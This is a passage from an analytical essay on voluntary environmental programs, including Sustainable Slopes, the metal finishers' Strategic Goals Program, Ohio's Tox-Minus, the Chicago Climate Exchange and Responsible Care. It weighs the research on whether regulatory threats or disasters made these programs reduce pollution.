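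The association hoped that endorsers would do more over time, and suggested that they audit their operations, collect data and report their progress. By 2005 endorsers had an annual self-assessment tool, according to *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes* in the trade publication SAM Magazine. The association also surveyed its members every year and published a report. But the program had no specific environmental standards, third-party oversight or sanctions for poor performance, as *Is Greener Whiter* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) pointed out. Resorts that endorsed the charter got a Sustainable Slopes logo, which High Country News compared to the labels on organic vegetables and free-range chicken.

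Before settling on these terms, the association invited more than a thousand people to comment. About 200 did so over nine months, some at meetings run by an independent policy organization. Twelve partner organizations supported the charter, including the EPA, the Forest Service, the Department of Energy and an environmental group, the Conservation Law Foundation. They offered to help resorts in their areas of expertise, but the charter gave them no role in checking what resorts did. Rivera and De Leon criticized the EPA and the Forest Service for lending the program their credibility, according to Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry's Voluntary Environmental Program*.

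By 2005, 178 ski areas had signed the charter, a little over half of the 332 resorts the association had represented a few years earlier. Trellis' *Ski Resort Industry Climbs Toward Sustainability* put the share of the industry at about 75%. Both figures could be right if the signatories were larger than average, which would matter for the comparisons below because large resorts have more to build.

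### A regulatory threat but no disaster

No accident at a ski resort led to the charter. The closest thing to a crisis came in 1998, when arsonists burned down buildings at Vail, in Colorado, to protest its expansion into lynx habitat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conservationists' newest foe* reported that more than 150 resorts had ratified the principles before the fire. That conflicts with the charter's own dates, since the association's board adopted the mission statement in October 1999 and the full text followed in June 2000. The fire may therefore have added to the pressure on the industry, although it was an attack on a resort rather than environmental damage caused by one.

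The industry did face a threat from the Forest Service. About 90% of ski areas in the western United States are on public land leased from the agency, according to an activist in Trellis' *Ski Areas Graded on Environmental Practices*. In the late 1990s the agency was revising its land-use plans, as a 1976 law required. Environmentalists favored a draft with new limits on skiing and resort development. One proposal for Colorado's White River National Forest, home to Vail, Aspen and Breckenridge, would have banned any expansion of ski areas. *Is greener whiter* (Rivera, 2011) describes Sustainable Slopes as one of the industry's strategies for resisting such plans.

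The final plan for White River was milder. It cut the area set aside for downhill skiing from 93,000 acres to 51,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In certain surveys on ski resorts, it's not easy being green* (2003). Resorts there had 19,616 skiable acres in the 2002–03 season, and forest officials said that ski areas typically use only about 45% of the land set aside for them. At that rate, the new plan left room for about 23,000 skiable acres, 18% more than resorts had. The charter might have helped the industry get these terms, but property developers, recreation groups and local politicians had also opposed the stricter plans, so it is hard to tell how much the charter mattered.

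Sustainable Slopes thus began without a crisis, but with a threat of regulation in the background. The threat concerned where resorts could expand, and the charter asked for little on this subject, though it included promises about almost everything else. Its planning principles asked resorts to consult local people and avoid outstanding natural resources "to the extent practical". The association wrote that the principles could not fully address when and where new development should occur, and that each project should be judged on its merits. By contrast, the Niagara Falls hoteliers mentioned earlier, who also depended on scenery, agreed to limit development.

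The industry did not oppose all regulation. High Country News reported that at least 71 resorts supported the McCain-Lieberman Climate Stewardship Act, a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Warmer winters threaten ski resorts, and other industries would have paid most of the bill's cost, whereas limits on new ski runs would have restricted the resorts themselves.

### Who joined, and how they scored

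Rivera and De Leon studied the program's first years at western ski areas. They found that resorts were more likely to take part if they faced closer federal oversight and stronger environmental demands from state agencies, local environmental groups and public opinion. This is consistent with resorts joining to protect themselves from regulators and critics. Similarly, firms with a recent enforcement action against them were more likely to join the 33/50 program.

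Rivera and De Leon's more controversial finding was that participants tended to have lower environmental ratings than non-participants. They wrote that participants "appear to be displaying free-riding behavior", hoping to gain a greener reputation without doing the work. They attributed this to the program's lack of standards, oversight and sanctions.

The ratings came from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an alliance of conservation groups that published an annual scorecard. SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004) reports that the study used scorecard data from 2001 and 2002, and that the researchers said they had chosen it because no other third-party information was available. The ski association's Geraldine Link replied that the coalition graded resorts mainly on its own estimates of the impact of their growth, whereas Sustainable Slopes covered energy,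 water, waste and transport. Link also found it ironic that the researchers criticized the program for having no independent audit while relying on unaudited data themselves.

In its press release, *2004/2005 Ski Area Environmental Grades*, the coalition announced that independent research had validated its methods. But the study used the coalition's scorecard because it was the only data available, which does not validate the methods behind it. Any flaws in what the scorecard measured would also affect the study's findings.

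### How the coalition graded resorts

The first scorecard, in 2000, covered 51 resorts and had 11 criteria. Several concerned growth, such as expanding ski runs into undisturbed forest, building homes on undeveloped land and altering sensitive terrain. Recycling, water conservation, energy conservation and pollution reduction shared a single criterion, although much of the charter is about them. The coalition got its information from surveys it sent to the resorts and from public documents such as environmental impact statements and expansion proposals, and it sometimes had to file freedom-of-information requests.

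The coalition kept changing the formula. By the 2004–05 edition, the formula had 24 criteria and gave more weight to voluntary measures such as using wind power and saving water. Previously, an expansion had counted toward the grade until it was five years old. Under the new system, its effect faded over the five years.

Duhigg's *Ski resorts barely make eco grade* reported that a resort's expansion over the previous five years determined 70% of its grade, which is the best-known figure in the dispute. At that weight, a resort that did nothing about recycling, water or energy could score 70 out of 100 if it didn't expand. The figure describes one edition that covered 76 resorts, and the weights in the 2001 and 2002 editions may have been different. According to Outside's *What Good Is the Ski Area Scorecard*, a later edition gave 30 points out of 100 to expansion into untouched terrain. That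 doesn't contradict the 70%, because the coalition also took off points for expansion into land that was already disturbed.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose that members of the program expand more than non-members but manage their operations better.

| | Expansion score | Score for everything else | Grade if expansion counts for 70% | Grade if expansion counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
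| Members | 50 | 80 | 59 | 71 |
| Non-members | 70 | 60 | 67 | 63 |

Members look worse under the first set of weights and better under the second, even though the resorts' practices are the same. Researchers can use selection models to adjust for which resorts joined the program, but they still have to choose how much a new ski run should count against a recycling scheme.

The coalition had a reasonable argument for giving expansion so much weight. Its chairman, Jeff Berman, said that recycling in no way makes up for destroying old-growth forest. He also pointed out that skiing acreage at the White River resorts had more than doubled in 20 years while visits had risen by only 28%, so the resorts were not just making room for more skiers. Link answered that customers want fresh terrain and slopeside lodging, and that a business can't promise never to grow. They disagreed partly about what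 being green means for a ski resort, which better data would not settle.

Missing answers may have been a bigger problem than the weights. Only about half of the 70 resorts in the 2002 edition answered the coalition's survey. In the later edition that Outside describes, more than half the questions depended on the survey. If a resort didn't reply, the coalition used its previous answers or other public information, and the resort lost points when there was none. Berman accused the ski association of discouraging resorts from replying. Link denied telling them what to do but said the association "educate[d] members" about the survey's bias. If this made resorts that had endorsed the charter less likely than others to reply, they would have got lower grades just for not answering.

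Link also accused the coalition of giving failing grades to some resorts that its members were suing. Berman confirmed the lawsuits but denied that they affected the grades.

### A second study, with separate scores

Rivera, de Leon and Koerber followed up in 2006 with *Is Greener Whiter Yet?*, which covers western ski areas from 2001 to 2005. It is more useful for judging the industry's objection because it looks at separate areas of performance as well as the overall rating. Participants did no better than non-participants overall, or at managing expansion, managing pollution, or protecting wildlife and habitat. They scored significantly higher on conserving natural resources.

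Pollution has its own score, so the weight of expansion in the overall grade can't explain that result. The charter also has principles on pollution and wildlife, so these scores cover promises the association made. But the coalition based the scores on incomplete answers and its own judgments about what counts, and they don't rule out a small advantage.

Members scored higher on resource conservation, which gives the association some support. Missing answers can't explain that result if they mainly lowered members' scores. But the charter may not have caused the difference. The association itself noted that using resources efficiently can save money in the long run, so members may have conserved resources for that reason. Larger resorts may also have had more staff to find such savings, whether or not they had signed the charter.

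### Adverse selection or free-riding?

The industry's objection to the scorecard doesn't affect the finding about who joined or the criticism of the program's design, because neither depends on the scorecard. Anyone can check the criticism of the design against the charter. The finding of lower ratings is harder to interpret. It seems to show that members had a worse record on what the coalition cared about most, mainly expansion, but it doesn't show that they used more energy or produced more waste than other resorts.

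The timing also makes it weak evidence of what the charter did. If the 2001 and 2002 scorecards counted expansions from the previous five years, more than half of that period came before the charter existed. Resorts would also have planned many of the later projects before June 2000. An expansion in 1999–2000 was still the main reason that Vail, which took part in the program, came last in the 2003–04 scorecard, according to High Country News' *Ski areas get greener*.

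This makes adverse selection the better explanation for the lower ratings. Resorts with controversial expansion plans had the most to gain from a green reputation, especially with the Forest Service, and the program did not screen anyone out. But the same pattern could arise without that motive. Large resorts on federal land are more likely to expand and to face federal oversight. They may also be more likely to have staff who deal with the trade association, and so to sign the charter.

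The evidence for free-riding is weaker, because the charter never defined a member's share of the effort. Unlike a WasteWise member that didn't report, a ski resort that endorsed the charter and then cleared forest for new runs might have broken no commitment, as long as it had considered the alternatives. Symbolic cooperation is a more plausible charge, but testing it would require following the same resorts from before they joined, and the first scorecard came out several months after the charter.

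It is also unclear how much membership could improve the resorts' reputations. An association representative told The Christian Science Monitor that skiers chose resorts for their terrain and conditions and always would. If that is right, the logo mattered little to customers, and membership mostly helped resorts in their relations with regulators and local critics.

Membership was a poor guide to an individual resort's grade. At least four of the ten resorts with the best grades in 2004–05 were among the charter's first endorsers, as were at least five of the ten with the worst. Those four were Alpine Meadows in California and three Aspen Skiing Company mountains. The endorsers in the bottom ten included Breckenridge, Copper Mountain and Crested Butte in Colorado, which each received an F.

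Aspen had gone further than the charter by adopting ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. The audits check, among other things, whether a company keeps records and follows its own procedures. Passing them does not prove good environmental performance, but resorts could use the Sustainable Slopes logo without passing any such audit. In 2005 Aspen was the only ski company with the certification, though Jackson Hole in Wyoming was working toward it.

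### Changes since 2005

After five years, the association set out to revise the program to "recognize higher levels of performance while encouraging broad participation". The main proposal was tiers of membership, much as Delmas and Keller suggested for WasteWise. Sources told SAM Magazine that a resort might reach the gold tier by winning an environmental award two years running, meeting a green building standard, or getting third-party certification of its environmental plan or claims. Only the last option would have had an outsider check the plan or claims themselves.

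Auden Schendler, Aspen's environmental director, supported the tiers because resorts would be embarrassed to be seen in a low one, but wanted stricter ones. Schendler proposed clubs for resorts with ISO 14001 certification and for those that bought a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Others thought a trade association could not be expected to police its members. Even Rocky Smith of Colorado Wild, one of the groups behind the scorecard, agreed that the association couldn't do any "heavy-duty enforcement", but thought it could ask resorts to examine everything they did. John Gitchell, a consultant and former environmental manager at Vail Resorts, suggested that environmental organizations could verify the resorts' claims instead.

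The association later added a separate program, the Climate Challenge, in which resorts measure their greenhouse gas emissions, set a target and work to reduce them. Outside noted that the Climate Challenge had a reporting protocol, while Sustainable Slopes still did not closely vet what resorts did.

Sustainable Slopes has kept growing. More than 190 ski areas had endorsed it by 2010, according to Little and Needham (2011), and over 200 have now. The National Ski Areas Association updated the program in 2020, according to its description of the badges it awards. The current version covers ten topics. Resorts that take a pledge can earn badges and apply for grants for environmental projects, according to the association's *Sustainable Slopes*. Badges give a resort some reason to do more than sign, as the tiers were meant to, but how much they reveal depends on who checks the work behind them.

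The pledge is still much more popular than the Climate Challenge, the program that calls for measured results. Every resort in the state association Ski California has taken the pledge, but only "several" have joined the Climate Challenge.

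## Programs backed by a regulatory threat or a binding cap

Sustainable Slopes had a regulatory threat behind it, but the threat concerned expansion, while the program's charter mostly covered other things. Members of three other programs faced more direct pressure. Metal finishers joined the Strategic Goals Program while the EPA was proposing limits on their wastewater. Ohio's Tox-Minus initiative began with letters to 100 of the state's biggest polluters. Companies joined the Chicago Climate Exchange voluntarily, but then had a legal duty to meet a cap on their emissions. If other programs achieved little because their members faced no pressure, these three should have done better. There are some signs that they did, but the evidence is weaker than the published conclusions suggest.

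### A wastewater rule for metal finishers

Metal finishers clean, plate and coat metal parts. Most are small firms with a single plant, and half of the plants have fewer than ten employees. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on wastewater from metal finishers and other metalworking plants. It proposed a stricter version in 2001 and argued against exempting metal finishers. In 2003 it exempted them because it found that the rule would close half of the industry's job shops.

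In *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (2009), Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton studied what metal finishers did while the threat lasted. The industry evidently took the threat seriously, since its trade association hailed the exemption as "the achievement of a generation", according to their 2007 working paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*.

The EPA and several trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program at the end of 1997. The threatened rule had helped the negotiators agree on the program's terms. Members promised to reach seven goals by 2002, such as halving their water use and cutting their releases of organic TRI chemicals by 90%. The baseline was 1992, so members could count cuts they had made before joining. They got free environmental audits, technical help and interns to do the program's paperwork. By 2002, 550 plants had joined. A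 resource center tracked each member's progress but did not give the EPA data that identified individual plants.

A member that did nothing therefore had little to fear from the program itself. The threat came from the rule, which would have applied to members and non-members alike. A plant could protect itself by using less of the chemicals the rule covered. It could also help the industry look responsible enough to avoid the rule, but every other plant would share that benefit.

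### Separating the threat from the program

Brouhle and colleagues compared the air emissions of 199 plants in 1995–96 with those in 2002–03. Sixty-five of the plants had joined the program before 2000. The rule concerned water, but the study used air emissions because most of the plants reported no releases to surface water, and the same solvents, acids and metals pollute both air and water.

They measured the effect of membership using each plant's predicted likelihood of joining, based on traits such as whether it belonged to the trade association. They measured the effect of the threat using the share of a plant's air emissions that came from chemicals covered by the proposed rule. A falling share meant the plant was becoming less vulnerable. The table converts their estimates for total air emissions into percentages.

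| Comparison | Difference in the change in emissions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plant certain to join, compared with one certain not to | −74% | −96% to +53% |
| Plant whose covered share fell by 10 points, compared with one whose share did not change | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Brouhle and colleagues conclude that the threat was associated with significant cuts by members and non-members, and that the program added little, if anything. The estimate in the first row does not justify the conclusion about the program. It is not statistically significant, but its interval ranges from very large cuts to a large increase.

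The result for the threat is partly arithmetic, although it looks more solid. Suppose a plant emits 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 pounds of others, then cuts its covered emissions to 25 pounds because a customer asks for a different coating. Its total emissions fall by a quarter, and the covered share falls from 50% to 33%. The plant would count as evidence that the threat worked, even if its managers didn't know about the rule.

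A better test would be whether plants that started with a larger covered share later made larger cuts. Brouhle and colleagues used the starting share only to explain which plants joined. It had the expected effect on joining, but that effect was significant only among plants that had also reported emissions in 1993.

The average covered share fell three points from 39%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change given how much plants varied. If the threat had been the main cause of the industry's cuts, emissions of covered chemicals should have fallen noticeably faster than emissions of the rest, unless plants adopted cleaner processes that reduced both. At the second row's rate, a three-point fall corresponds to a cut of about 9%, while average emissions per plant fell by 49% between 1995 and 2003.

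The raw averages don't show whether membership reduced emissions either. Members' emissions fell by 7% over those years and non-members' by 56%. Measured from 1996 instead, the declines were 30% and 46%. A few large emitters dominate the averages, and one unusual year can change the comparison.

The timing offers some support for the program. Up to 1999–2000, plants likely to join cut their emissions less than other plants. After that they cut more, as the EPA was tightening its proposal. Brouhle and colleagues suggest members may have wanted to show regulators that the program worked, or its technical help may have taken time to have an effect.

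But the estimates for the two periods are too extreme to take literally. They imply that a plant certain to join would have ended the first period with almost seven times the emissions of a similar plant certain not to join, and would then have cut its emissions by 95% relative to that plant in the second period. The apparent gain in the second period also disappears for a plant that joined because its trade association encouraged it to. Belonging to the association made a plant about 36 percentage points more likely to join the program, which in the model implies lower emissions after 2000, but the model also links association membership directly to higher emissions, and that effect is larger.

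### Ohio writes to its biggest polluters

Ohio regularly ranked among the most polluted states in the TRI, and the bad publicity led its environmental agency to start Tox-Minus in September 2007. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) reports that the agency invited 100 of the top emitters and gave them a month to commit. Forty-four joined, as did nine other plants that reported to the TRI.

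Each member chose its own five-year goal, which the agency published. Members had to submit a plan and report progress every year. All 53 supplied information for the first progress report and 42 for the second, a much better record than WasteWise's.

The recruitment materials did not threaten regulation, so companies faced no specific penalty for ignoring the letter. But they learned from it that their regulator had listed them among the state's worst polluters, and they might have guessed that Ohio would require cuts if voluntary ones failed. Griffiths and colleagues therefore looked for an effect of receiving the letter as well as an effect of joining.

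They matched 48 members with 48 non-members that had similar earlier emissions, inspections and types of business. Average air emissions per plant, in pounds, changed as follows.

| Group | 2003 | 2008 | 2012 | Change, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members (48) | 1,006,000 | 703,000 | 312,000 | −56% |
| Matched non-members (48) | 801,000 | 625,000 | 352,000 | −44% |
| All non-members (264) | 272,000 | 189,000 | 100,000 | −47% |

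Griffiths and colleagues then used a "triple difference", which extends difference-in-differences by comparing members with non-members and invited plants with uninvited ones in the same model. Among plants that did not join, those that had received an invitation letter cut their emissions by about 708,000 pounds more than those that had not. Among invited plants, those that joined cut about 182,000 pounds more than those that did not. The researchers suggest that companies may have read the invitation as a warning.

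If that is right, the invitation letter did more to reduce releases than the program did. But the letter's effect disappeared when Griffiths and colleagues measured percentage changes instead of pounds. The estimate for invited non-members was then an increase of about 3%, far from statistically significant. They suggest that these plants tried to reduce the total that the TRI would show and ignored percentages because they had not set percentage goals.

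Plant size is a simpler explanation. Ohio invited these plants because they emitted the most. If every plant in the state had halved its emissions for unrelated reasons, one that emitted a million pounds would have cut 500,000 and one that emitted 100,000 would have cut 50,000. The difference-in-differences estimate of the letter's effect would then be a cut of 450,000 pounds. The actual estimate is larger than the average matched non-member's total emissions in 2008. Its comparison group is also small, since only about 14 of the 48 matched non-members had not been invited.

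The evidence on whether joining reduced emissions is inconclusive. In percentage terms, the model estimates that members cut their emissions by more than half compared with similar non-members, but the estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant. The evidence is a little stronger for chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act. Members cut these more than non-members did in both pounds and percentages, though the percentage result is significant only at the 10% level. Companies may have joined to forestall stricter rules on those chemicals. Existing rules may also have affected members more.

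Ohio ranked seventh in the country for total toxic releases in 2020, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission (2022). This ranking doesn't measure whether Tox-Minus worked, because a state's rank also depends on what other states release.

### A binding cap that companies chose

The Chicago Climate Exchange opened in 2003, when US companies faced no federal limit on greenhouse gases. In a presentation, the Chicago Climate Exchange (2009) described its members' commitments as legally binding. The first phase required members to cut emissions to 4% below their 1998–2001 average by 2006, and the second required 6% below their baseline by 2010. More than 400 organizations joined, including large utilities such as American Electric Power. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Climate Exchange*, the exchange used independent verification.

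A member could meet its target by cutting its own emissions or by buying allowances. A utility whose emissions stayed at its baseline of 10 million tons would need to buy 400,000 tons' worth of allowances in 2006, which would cost $800,000 at an assumed price of $2 a ton. Climate Challenge had no such penalty. Unlike an idle member in the first section's model, an idle member of the exchange had to pay even if no outsider noticed its inaction, though it would pay little if the allowance price was low.

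However, the cap was probably not demanding. Farleigh explains in *The Chicago Climate Exchange* that the founding members chose the 4% figure by consensus, as a goal they all felt they could reach. A company whose emissions had already fallen by that much since the baseline years did not need to cut them further.

The best evidence on what members did comes from a comparison of power plants owned by member companies with similar plants owned by non-members. It uses matching and difference-in-differences, and adjusts for each plant's emissions trend before its owner joined. Membership was associated with lower total carbon dioxide emissions, but only when the sample included companies without publicly traded shares. The plants emitted less mainly because they generated less electricity, and their emissions per unit of electricity rose.

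Whether that helped the climate depends on who supplied the missing electricity. Suppose a member's plant cuts its output from 1,000 to 800 MWh while its emissions rise from 0.90 to 0.95 tons per MWh. Its total emissions fall from 900 tons to 760, which moves the member closer to its target. But if a non-member's plant makes up the other 200 MWh at 0.90 tons per MWh, it emits another 180 tons, and combined emissions rise by 40 tons.

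The cap may not have caused the lower output either. A utility that expected its sales to fall had good reason to join, since it could meet the cap without effort and sell its spare allowances. Matching on past emissions can't rule this out, because utilities with similar past emissions may have expected different future sales.

### The same test for a disclosure program

The same comparison covered the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit program that asks companies to tell investors about their emissions and how they manage them. Participants don't have to cut emissions, and a company that discloses but does nothing more risks only its investors' disapproval. Participation was not associated with lower emissions or lower output, and emissions per unit of electricity rose in this program too.

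On these results, a binding cap on total emissions lowered members' totals, but disclosure did not. That fits the idea that companies respond to the specific measure they are held accountable for. But results for the disclosure program seem to depend heavily on the analysis. Matisoff (2011), in *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, used similar methods and found the opposite result, that participants' plants emitted less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. Matisoff also found no effect on total emissions, and no effect of any kind from state laws that required companies to report their emissions.

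Investors did not seem to expect the exchange's cap to cost much. *Market Effects of Voluntary Climate Action by Firms* found no significant change in share prices when companies announced they were joining the exchange. The shares of Climate Leaders members fell by about 1%, although that program had no binding cap. Progress on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gases nationally, raised the returns of exchange members. This suggests that investors valued membership as preparation for regulation.

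The House passed the bill, but it failed in the Senate in 2010. That November, Wagner reported in *CCX, RIP* that the exchange's trading program would close the following month. The program's second phase was due to end that year anyway, so the bill's failure may not have been the only reason for the closure. Still, companies had less reason to prepare for a national cap after Congress failed to pass one.

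### Can pressure replace a disaster?

These programs only weakly support the idea that pressure can substitute for a disaster. In the first two, the pressure also fell on companies outside the program. A metal finisher could respond to the threatened rule, or an Ohio plant to the letter, without joining. If the pressure did reduce pollution, the voluntary programs may have contributed little. Only the exchange tied the penalty to membership, and its members chose how strict the cap would be.

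A threat to a whole industry also lets firms free-ride. Segerson notes that threats raise issues that financial incentives do not, and how the regulator words the threat can matter a great deal. In the first section's example, where regulation would cost each of 100 firms 50 and abating costs a net 7, each firm waits for the others. Suppose instead that the regulator promises to regulate unless at least 60 firms abate. If exactly 60 do, any one of them that stops saves 7 but triggers regulation that costs it 50. All 60 have a reason to continue, while the other 40 free-ride.

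This works only if firms believe the regulator. Abating is worthwhile if they put the chance *q* that it will carry out the threat above 14% (50*q* > 7). The threat also fails if firms expect too few others to take part. Other industries would not have learned from the metal finishers' exemption that voluntary cuts earn relief, because the EPA justified the exemption by the number of shops that would close.

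Research has found that companies respond to other regulatory threats, though often by changing what they report. The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (2018) reports that US and foreign companies had disclosed about as much to the Carbon Disclosure Project before the EPA proposed limits on power plants' carbon dioxide in 2014. After the proposal, US companies' disclosure scores rose faster than foreign companies' scores, even though the limits never took effect.

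In March 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, asked for public comment on climate disclosure, a first step toward possible rules. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) examines how often companies then revised emissions figures they had already reported voluntarily, counting only revisions of 5% or more. The share of public companies making such a revision in a given year rose from 2.6% to 12.2%. Private companies, which the commission does not oversee, showed no comparable jump.

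Companies that already had outside verification made fewer upward corrections. Those that raised their figures went on to invest more in cutting emissions, so the threat may have changed companies' behavior as well as their reporting. The threat also exposed errors in voluntary reports that investors had relied on for years.

Some evidence suggests that regulatory threats reduce pollution itself. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* reports that toxic releases fell where the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, was greater. But places with many conservationists may also have more demanding customers and neighbors, which could explain part of the decline.

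Evidence from Canada weighs against relying on threats. Harrison and Antweiler (2003), in *Incentives for pollution abatement*, used the national inventory of pollutant releases to compare the effects of actual regulation, threatened regulation and public pressure. Most of the reported reductions, which many people had assumed were voluntary, came from direct regulation of a fairly small number of polluters. Federal rules also had strong effects on other plants, while the response to threats was much weaker. Some of the reductions were less useful than they looked, because companies were sending more waste to land disposal, underground wells and other communities.

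## Responsible Care: a program founded after a disaster

If 33/50 and similar programs had weak results because no disaster preceded them, a program founded after one should do better on the same tests. The closest comparison is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry created after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. Researchers evaluated it using TRI data, as they had with 33/50, and found that its members cut toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and perhaps more slowly. Its record on accidents may be better.

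### What the industry promised after Bhopal

Barnett and King quote a vice president of Dow Chemical who called Bhopal "the wake-up call" for the industry to act, because an accident at one company would hurt all the others, however well they performed. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry also expected stricter regulation, especially after a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia.

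The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution and customers' handling of products. They described what companies should do but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

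Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had never expelled one. A board member described its approach as gentle, with no enforcement behind it.

### Members' emissions in the 1990s

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990, but members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its industry and number of employees. They counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted, and as improving if that excess shrank.

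Members started out dirtier than similar companies. Most of them already belonged to the association when it made Responsible Care compulsory, so they had not joined for the sake of the program, and the difference is weak evidence of adverse selection.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members after adjustment for size, industry and initial performance. Before any adjustment, King and Lenox's data show almost no difference between the two groups. The adjustment for initial performance matters a great deal because members started out dirtier. Dirtier companies usually improve faster, so members should have improved faster than non-members. That standard is fair if dirtier companies have more cheap cuts left to make, but less so if they mostly catch up by chance, for instance because a year with a large spill tends to be followed by a normal one.

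When King and Lenox also adjusted for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant. This estimate depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is not very informative.

Comparing the years before and after the program began is more convincing. In one version, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. This gap remained significant after adjustment for permanent differences between companies, but the data cover only three years before the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members by turning critics' attention to companies outside the program. If so, comparing the two groups understates what the program achieved.

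The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Lenox also said that many members were doing almost nothing, and that this canceled out the efforts of companies such as DuPont.

### A test that uses companies' other plants

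Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account better for companies choosing whether to join. They predicted a plant's membership from the traits of the company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the pollution cuts anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, even though nothing has changed there.

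This works only if the pressure in New Jersey doesn't also lead Dow to clean up in Louisiana, for example by adopting a company-wide policy. The researchers' statistical checks found no sign of this, but they can't rule it out. For companies with a single plant, the researchers had to rely on other predictors, including whether the company had been a member the year before. This approach is weaker because whatever led a company to both join and pollute last year may still be affecting it.

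An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In a simple adjusted comparison, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction for self-selection, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% cut to a 12% increase, so a substantial benefit was unlikely.

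With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, they later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about four years of progress. The difference between the two versions suggests that the estimated increase depends heavily on the sample and method. Neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

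### Why membership might weaken the pressure to improve

King and Lenox describe how joining an environmental program might increase a company's pollution. Membership can work like insurance, because after an accident or a lawsuit, a company can point to the codes as proof that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders can't tell which members follow the codes, careless members get the same protection as careful ones.

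Regulators may have gone easier on members too. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that members received fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than non-members. Planned inspections aren't prompted by recent problems at a plant, so they are a good test of favorable treatment. But they concern worker safety, so having fewer of them can't directly explain higher emissions.

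The program also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, the average accident lowered the shares of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the program started. It shrank because accidents at members' plants did less harm to other companies than before.

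Barnett and King think better communication is the likely reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. Self-regulation could then have weakened over time, because members had less reason to put pressure on a careless company once its accidents no longer hurt the rest.

### Accidents and worker safety

The industry's best defense is its safety record, which matters here because Bhopal was an accident rather than routine pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. They studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital.

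Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, so the result depends on an estimate of how many they would have had without the program. The researchers based this estimate on the share of a company's toxic releases that came from hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share had to cut their emissions under the Clean Air Act anyway, which made joining cheaper. The researchers argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust air does little to prevent accidents, so this share should affect accidents only through membership.

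The slides titled *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give the figures below, in accidents per 100 plants a year. The second column counts only accidents that involved process safety, such as leaks and explosions, or violations related to the program's codes.

| | All accidents | Process-safety or code-related accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 |
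| Members, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, estimated with the program | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members, estimated without the program | 4.31 | 6.70 |

The last row is hard to believe. It implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members. It also gives a higher rate for a subset of accidents than for all accidents, which is impossible. Both estimated reductions are significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

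Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with similar plants and found a much smaller reduction: 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 30% compared with members' actual rate. This estimate is more plausible, though it has the usual limits of matching.

The program could plausibly have reduced accidents but not emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents cost the company itself money through liability and insurance, and that managers can prevent some with closer attention alone. Chief executives had to sign the annual safety reports, and those from leading companies put pressure on laggards at regional meetings. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and many TRI chemicals were unregulated, so a company gained little by releasing less. In the first section's model, preventing accidents has a higher *s* (the money a firm saves for itself)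 and a lower *c* (the cost of acting) than cutting emissions.

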